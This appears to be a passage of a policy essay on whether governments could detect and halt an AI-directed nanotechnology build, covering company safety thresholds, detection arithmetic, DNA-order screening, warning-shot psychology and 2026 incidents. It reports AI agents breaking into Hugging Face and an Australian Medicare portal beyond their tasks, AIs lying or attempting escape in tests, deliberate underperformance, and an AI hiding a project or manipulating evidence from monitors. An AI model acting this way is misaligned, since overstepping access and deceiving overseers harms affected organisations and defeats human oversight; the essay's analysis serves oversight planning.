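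In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the corresponding level applies only once AI has substantially sped up progress compared with the past, so an official who waited for it would learn of the speed-up only after it had happened. Google's other level, at which AI could, at a comparable cost, do all the work of any team improving Google's models, might come earlier or later. Neither level would help if superintelligence came from the cheap and neglected kind of AI that Byrnes expects.

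### What the companies count as dangerous

Suppose the engineers in March work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Their company publishes a list of abilities that call for special precautions, and nanotechnology isn't on it.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Yes, together with radiological and nuclear | Yes; nuclear and radiological under study |
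| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other abilities | Sabotage by misaligned AI; robotics and weapons research, named but not yet tested | Manipulation; stealth | Long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance, among others, under study |
| Nanotechnology | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Anthropic comes closest, with a threshold for automated research that covers fields in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons development and robotics. For now, it tests only AI research, because it considers that field easier to assess than the others and thinks a speed-up there could bring on the other dangers very quickly.

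OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI's abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also lists areas that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI may change both lists. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023.

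The omission could affect whether anyone calls the official. Google aims to inform government authorities when a model reaches one of the company's critical levels and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A model that could design an assembler but had reached none of those levels wouldn't meet these conditions.

Anthropic's second biological threshold concerns AI that can substitute for the few hundred specialists able to develop entirely new chemical or biological weapons. An AI able to design molecular machinery would very likely have passed that threshold already, especially if it started with proteins. The existing thresholds may therefore work as a rough substitute for one on nanotechnology, but a company whose AI crossed them would be looking for a different danger.

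The paperwork for adding a category would be easy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Deciding when a model had reached the new level would be much harder, because nobody could build the device to check the plan. Google admits that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis, and warns that outsiders may work harder at drawing out a model's abilities than Google's own testers do.

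A government tester could try such a category first. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests in areas important to national security. A series of harmless molecular design tests, repeated on each company's models, would fit into that work, and the official would not have to rely on whichever company responded.

### How early a threshold can warn

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in a new model. Its earlier models had reached only the level below. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model, Astra, was the first to reach Critical. The first announcement came within a day of OpenAI's conclusion, but people outside the company had no gradual series of readings to prepare them.

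Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it finds between reports that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. A build would take 25 days if the AI got all five stages right the first time, so it could finish before the analysis was due.

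Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. How far below the critical level the alert should be depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a company runs a full assessment every six months and an AI's failure rate on some task halves every two months. The alert must then go off while the AI still fails eight times as often as it would at the critical level. If the failure rate halves every month, the factor is 64. Google says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress has made its safety margin too small.

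OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as an indicator that isn't tied to any one danger. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the company considers perplexity the most promising basis for general capability thresholds, alongside other tests, and will publish its own progress. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, the same as if there were eight equally likely options.

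Developers calculate perplexity from the probabilities a model assigns to text, so they need less cooperation from the model than when they give it a task. But nobody knows what perplexity an AI would have when it became able to design an assembler. Officials could use published figures to see how fast general ability was rising, though they would still need the harmless design tests to find out what the AI could do with it.

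### Atoms placed and parts copied

The success rate for each step limits how large a structure anyone can build. If each step fails with probability *e* and nobody corrects mistakes, the number of steps that have an even chance of all succeeding is about

**0.69 / *e***

If each step has a 7 percent chance of failing, a builder has about an even chance of completing ten steps without a failure. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, the number rises to about 690 steps. For the same odds, Drexler's billion-atom replicator would need fewer than one failure in 1.4 billion steps. Builders who inspect and repair their work can tolerate a much higher failure rate, so observers should record the mistakes that remain after checking and how long the checking takes.

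The size of the largest structure is easier to track. Getting from the eighteen atoms placed in Ottawa to a billion would take about 26 doublings, which means 26 years if the record doubles every year and a little over two if it doubles every month. Either way, there would be many intermediate records to observe. But a builder could skip most of them by joining large ready-made blocks instead of placing atoms one at a time, which is roughly what Drexler's protein route does.

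The first self-made part would be a more telling milestone. So far the Ottawa team has relied on chemists to make its tools. Suppose that a future machine can make a fraction *c* of its own parts, and that outside suppliers provide enough parts for *S* complete machines a month. Each new machine needs only the remaining 1 − *c* from outside, so the number of new machines a month can be as high as

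***S* / (1 − *c*)**

If each machine made 90 percent of its own parts, the supply would be enough for 10 *S* machines, and at 99 percent it would be enough for 100 *S*. At 100 percent, suppliers would no longer limit the number. The same formula applies to the neutrons in Fermi's pile, so observers could likewise measure the distance to the threshold while the machines still depended on people.

The final few percent might take longest, because the hardest parts would be left until the end. Or an AI might redesign the machine around the parts it could already make and finish it in one step.

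Speed would still matter after that. One definition of nanotechnology with major consequences requires machinery that can produce its own weight in goods within three days. If all the output were more machinery, a gram would become a ton in about 60 days. That is far slower than Drexler's replicator, but faster than a response that takes three months.

Anyone tracking progress would have to watch only a few people. In 2022, a forecaster guessed that only $10 million to $100 million a year went to work well targeted at advanced nanotechnology, most of it to two projects. The forecaster recommended listing the most relevant research groups, the main bottlenecks and the most likely breakthroughs, so that someone would notice if progress sped up. The forecaster also warned that promoting the technology could attract people who wanted to build it, and that a detailed account of the steps involved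 could help them. It might therefore be better to publish how much progress has been made than to publish those steps.

Such a list could go out of date. The Ottawa company, for example, spent years filing patents instead of publishing papers. A lack of papers from a laboratory is a useful sign only to someone who remembers that it used to publish.

### Laboratories with fewer people in them

Every person who works on a build might notice something odd about it. Suppose that each has a 10 percent chance of doing so in any month, independently of the others, and that the build lasts six months. (The figures are invented.)

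| People in the laboratory | Chance that at least one notices |
|---|---|
| 5 | 96% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 1 | 47% |
| 0 | 0% |

If automation cut the staff from five to two, there would still be a good chance of detection. Automating the last two jobs would reduce that chance much more than automating the first three. An official should therefore ask which tasks still need a person, as well as what share of the work robots do. Those tasks include loading and preparation, even in the laboratory that GPT-5 directed.

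Real colleagues aren't independent, so five may be little better than one if they have all accepted the same innocent explanation. A laboratory without staff still has an owner, suppliers and an electricity bill, so the bottom row doesn't mean that nobody could find out.

### DNA orders and other purchases

In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, the AI has to order its first proteins from commercial suppliers. Many companies that make DNA to order already compare requested sequences with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and ask questions when something looks wrong. This screening is one of the few points at which an outsider examines a biological design before anyone makes it.

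At the start of 2026, screening still depended mainly on suppliers' own policies and on conditions attached to public money. In the United States, under a 2024 White House framework, federally funded researchers were to buy from suppliers that screen. An executive order of May 2025 gave officials ninety days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. Members of Congress have introduced several bills since 2023 to make screening compulsory, but none had passed by the start of 2026. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen as part of a wider biotechnology law, which the European Parliament and the member states still had to approve.

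Even a complete system would be an uncertain indicator of nanotechnology, because it is designed to catch known biological hazards. An order that passes is not evidence that nobody is building molecular machines. The records could still help investigators who had another reason for suspicion, if suppliers had kept them. The warning would be short, perhaps the days or weeks between an order and the next stage of the work.

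Investigators can also look for signs of progress in purchases of equipment and materials. In 2018 German authorities stopped a planned toxin attack after American intelligence passed on a tip about an unusually large online order. That one order was enough because someone recognised what it might be for.

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme is a much less encouraging case. From 1973 it operated behind a civilian pharmaceutical company and employed tens of thousands of people, yet its true nature became clear only after the Soviet collapse. Large projects leave many traces, but most can be explained as legitimate industry. In 2024 satellite images showed new buildings at a Russian military site that had once worked on biological weapons. Russian officials described the work as defensive, and nobody could tell from the photographs whether that was true.

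A builder of nanotechnology would have plausible explanations for its purchases too, since chip makers and universities regularly buy advanced microscopes and vacuum equipment. Suppliers and officials would learn more from a combination of purchases that made no sense for the stated business than from any single item. To recognise such a combination, they would need to know what that kind of business normally buys.

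### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an official puts the chance of a hidden project at 1 percent. An alarm based on purchases detects 80 percent of such projects, but also goes off in 5 percent of cases where there is no project.

Of 10,000 such cases, 100 would involve a hidden project and 9,900 would not. The alarm would go off in 80 of the 100 cases with a project and 495 of the 9,900 without one. If it went off, the chance of a project would be 80 in 575, or about 14 percent. If it stayed silent, the chance would be 20 in 9,425, or about 0.2 percent. An alarm would therefore justify a closer look but hardly a raid. Silence would be quite reassuring.

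Now suppose that the people or the AI behind the project hide it well enough to reduce detection from 80 percent to 10.

| | Detects 80% of projects | Detects 10% of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a project after an alarm | 14% | 2% |
| Chance of a project after silence | 0.2% | 0.95% |

Silence now lowers the official's estimate only from 1 percent to 0.95 percent, so the official learns almost nothing from it. The alarm looks the same as before and makes as many mistakes, so someone who had measured its performance on careless projects would still be reassured by its silence.

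The true detection rate is hard to estimate from past cases, because nobody can count the projects that were never found. A government could get a better estimate by asking a team to try to hide a harmless project, then checking whether the system detects it. That would measure how well people hide projects, but a superintelligence might hide them better.

The AI indicators help by changing the starting estimate. If design tests and research speed led the official to put the chance of a hidden project at 10 percent instead of 1, the original alarm would raise it to 64 percent. The same purchase could therefore call for a much more urgent response in some years than in others.

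A second alarm would also help. If two alarms with the original error rates went off in response to separate evidence, they would raise a 1 percent chance to 72 percent. Reports from a supplier and a customs officer about the same crate would count as only one alarm.

### Readings that don't depend on the AI's honesty

Fabrication milestones, the number of people a laboratory needs, and suppliers' records of orders and purchases can show progress even if the AI is dishonest, as long as it doesn't control the instruments or the records. For example, an AI that lies about a test still can't change the number of atoms in a structure that an outside laboratory has measured. It might still deceive the people who interpret the evidence, perhaps by giving an innocent reason for a purchase.

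Design tests and counts of experimental rounds depend partly on the AI's honesty, since it could deliberately underperform. An AI that is doing AI research would find it harder to hide how fast the research is going, but the company might leave the measurement to the same AI. Anthropic says in its policy that once AI can automate research, it may also be doing much of the analysis behind the company's judgements of risk, so the company should consider whether somebody or something has manipulated the evidence.

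Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble. The logs would be more useful if the AI under suspicion could neither edit them nor do all the searching.

Some indicators can still be measured later. If a company has kept its old models, testers can measure how their design ability improved, and laboratories can repeat a published experiment. Purchase and order records, logs of laboratory work and a baseline of normal buying have to exist before the build begins, because an official may be unable to find out in March what a laboratory received in January if nobody recorded it at the time. An agreement about which readings a company must report, and to whom, also has to be in place before the build.

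## Would people recognise a sign and act in time?

Even after receiving every reading, the official would have to decide that the readings meant danger and persuade other people to act. Yudkowsky doubts that people would manage this, however strong the evidence.

### Smoke under the door

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, no one responded even when the smoke made them cough.

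Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, explains that when smoke enters a room of students, each one tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and so sees only calm people. A fire alarm solves this problem. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false, but people leave when an alarm rings because they know everyone else has heard it too and they won't look foolish for walking out.

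Yudkowsky thinks there will be many signs of progress in AI but none that makes people agree it's time to act, because people can always explain an achievement away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people took it partly as evidence that chess was easier than they had thought. Experts may not recognise a sign much sooner than anyone else. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they achieved it two years later. At a conference where well-known researchers had agreed that human-level AI was far away, Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

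Yudkowsky expected this uncertainty to last until very near the end, when people might feel able to say that human-level AI was ten or fifteen years away. Forecasters already openly discuss superintelligence within a year or two, and Christiano called October's mathematics an alarming warning shot. Either Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about what people would dare to say, or the end is close. He was right that experts would keep disagreeing, since Erdil's median date for full automation is still 2040.

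One reader of the essay replied that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. Similarly, a government could choose a somewhat arbitrary threshold in advance, such as an AI needing only four rounds of experiments per stage, and rehearse its response. Like a fire alarm, the threshold wouldn't have to be a very reliable sign of danger. OpenAI had defined its Critical level for cyberattacks in advance, and it told the public within a day of concluding that a model might have reached that level.

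### Apollo 1 and COVID-19

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 people said the world would surely take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". The incidents were easy to dismiss because they happened only some of the time, in contrived experiments, and the AI might have been playing a role. When a later AI tries a little harder, people are already used to hearing about such behaviour.

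They also think companies could present a disaster caused by a weak AI as a reason to build stronger ones. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping with a weapon, its developer might say that the AI was too stupid to see through the trick and that a cleverer one would have refused.

The main example Yudkowsky and Soares give of a wasted warning is COVID-19. Experts had worried for years about laboratory leaks and about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Then a pandemic killed millions, and scientists couldn't rule out a laboratory accident as the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that an accident was the cause should have been enough to end the riskiest research, which few people do and which has brought little benefit. That research was continuing largely unrestricted in August 2025.

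But governments did react to the virus itself. Many closed schools and borders within weeks of recognising the danger, at enormous cost. They did much less to prevent the next pandemic. Stopping a build that is already under way requires a quick reaction like those closures, and COVID-19 is more encouraging about that than about long-term prevention.

The supplement contrasts AI developers with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. Engineers traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaky cooling line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. NASA later sent seven crews to land on the Moon, and six succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say the engineers could learn from the fire because they understood every part of the spacecraft, whereas AI developers retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding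 out what caused it.

That description was fairer in 2025 than it is now. The UK AI Security Institute looked for the cause of Claude Mythos 5's July attack, but its evidence is mixed and still far from identifying the specific cause.

An incident may prompt more action than any forecast. *preparing for a warning shot* argues that governments are often reactive by design, so a pause or compulsory oversight may become politically possible only after a failure. The Soviet satellite Sputnik had this effect in 1957. Americans already knew about Soviet nuclear weapons and missiles, but the satellite frightened them, and in less than a year Congress passed a law putting large sums into education. The shock also led to a race, though, and a shock about AI might do the same.

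### Eight criteria for a warning shot

People may not agree that a warning shot has occurred. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern's remark that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone who isn't already worried sees the same event as a minor bug that engineers can easily fix.

In August 2026 the MIRI Technical Governance Team's blog published eight criteria for predicting which events would lead to effective action against the danger of superintelligence. The table summarises the team's views on two kinds of event and applies the criteria to a third, in which a laboratory finds that an AI has ordered nanoscale experiments nobody can explain.

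| Criterion | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure | Unexplained nanoscale experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | Plausible | Plausible, though defenders may keep up | Plausible if the AI needs outside laboratories |
| Early enough to act on | Doubtful | Probably | Yes, if found early in the build |
| Makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if it stops a daily service | No |
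| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, as people get used to attacks | Doubtful |
| Unexpected | Yes | Only if unusually severe | Only to specialists |
| People attribute it to AI | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| Turns people against further AI development | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| A suitable response is ready | Not graded | Not graded | Not yet |

The team thinks a pandemic would be hard to attribute because investigators may never establish where the virus came from, let alone whether an AI helped to design it. Researchers still don't know where the 1918 influenza began. A severe pandemic could also keep governments busy while AI development continued. After a pandemic or a cyberattack, people would probably want more AI, to develop treatments or to defend computer networks.

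Past cyberattacks show that people react less to how technically serious an attack is than to how much it affects daily life. In 2015 attackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

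The team concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an appropriate response. Its standard is high, because it wants an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI and counts a response as effective only if it restrains that development. A government that responded by inspecting laboratories would not meet this standard, but it might still stop someone from building dangerous nanotechnology.

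### An order that nobody can explain

Suppose the manager of a commercial laboratory notices a series of orders for tiny structures unrelated to anything the customer sells. The manager calls the customer and learns that an AI placed the orders and none of the staff know why.

The customer's records would show that the AI was responsible, and if this happened on day 60 of a 200-day build, 140 days would remain. But nobody would have been hurt yet, and the only evidence would be a list of purchases. An AI ordering experiments wouldn't seem strange, since laboratories already make proteins that Claude designed. The customer's engineers might soon think of an innocent explanation, and the AI might supply one.

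This would almost certainly fail as a warning to the world, but it could still be enough to stop the build, because that takes only two organisations. The laboratory can refuse the next order and the customer can suspend the AI, without either being convinced that superintelligence is dangerous.

If nobody worked out what the experiments were for, another copy of the AI could place similar orders elsewhere a month later. To catch this, somebody would have to compare reports from several laboratories, and a laboratory manager would need to know whom to call. Screening companies look for known biological hazards, so checking a strange but apparently harmless structure might be nobody's responsibility.

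### What the companies did in 2026

According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI used the words "warning shot" in its public account of a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the number of signatories at about 1,337. MIRI notes that heads of AI companies have also called for a possible slowdown.

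Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a product because of a warning sign. OpenAI could make the decision alone, and it had another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready about seven weeks later.

But a company can cancel a model's release and still use the model internally. If the engineers in March had decided not to sell the AI that designed the device, it could still have run on their own computers and sent orders to a laboratory.

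Anthropic had moved the other way in February, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited that decision in a November statement criticising the company. A pause by one company does little to slow its rivals, which is a reasonable argument for seeking an international agreement instead. But a unilateral pause is the quickest response available, because nobody else has to agree to it. The tools the employees asked for in their letter had yet to be developed, so they couldn't have helped the official with a build already under way.

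### The Medicare breach

The best record of how long a response takes comes from Australia. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it never meant to release. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model's task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance programme, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones. It did not access patients' records.

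The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
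| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |
| 10 November | The government accepts a review's recommendations | 144 |

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review earlier tests. Australian government systems had not detected the breach, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

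OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The email it eventually sent was still incomplete. It said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but OpenAI's public statement on 28 September said that the model had retrieved some.

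Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that OpenAI promised that in future it would immediately notify those affected.

The email went to an address where the public reports security problems. Staff checked it once a day, and it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. The article counts from 18 June, the date in America at the time. The agency took five days to confirm the problem, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. If the official in March had relied on a similar address, the engineers' warning might have sat unread over a weekend.

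### How the delays compare with the notice

OpenAI had the incident on record 38 days before the news reached the Australian prime minister's office and 90 days before the government committed to new rules. The rules include compulsory reporting of AI incidents and a regulator. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Closing one laboratory wouldn't require a new law, so the 38 days are a better guide to how long a response would take in an emergency, though they don't include the time needed to close it.

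These figures could be too high, since nobody thought lives were at risk. They could also be too low for a hidden build, since OpenAI had a record of what its agent did and the agent wasn't carrying out a secret plan of its own.

Suppose the first sign is either a trace left on the day a build starts or the appearance of a precursor system. The table shows how much time national leaders would have left if the news took 92 days to reach them, as in the Medicare case, or 14 days. The 14-day delay is an invented target that allows a week for someone to spot the sign and a week for the government to confirm it.

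| Time from the first sign to the danger | Left after 92 days | Left after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week (Yudkowsky's 2008 guess for the whole build) | minus 85 days | minus 7 days |
| 25 days (five stages, each right first time) | minus 67 days | 11 days |
| 10 weeks (a precursor, with very fast smooth progress) | minus 22 days | 56 days |
| 200 days (five stages with eight rounds each) | 108 days | 186 days |
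| 2½ years (a precursor, with slower smooth progress) | about 820 days | about 900 days |

On Yudkowsky's original timeline, neither response would be fast enough, so people would have to prevent the build from starting. In the last two rows, even a government that handled the news as slowly as Australia did would have months to act. A faster response matters most for a build of 25 days or a precursor ten weeks ahead, where it would turn certain failure into a chance of success. But eleven days is very little time to find a laboratory and shut it down, unless somebody has already decided who has the authority to do so.

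The Australian agency confirmed the weakness within five days of receiving the email, so a week for the government's part looks achievable. Spotting the sign within a week is much more ambitious. AI companies currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring it. Such a law might have saved most of the 29 days that OpenAI spent checking, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when nobody had yet found anything to report.
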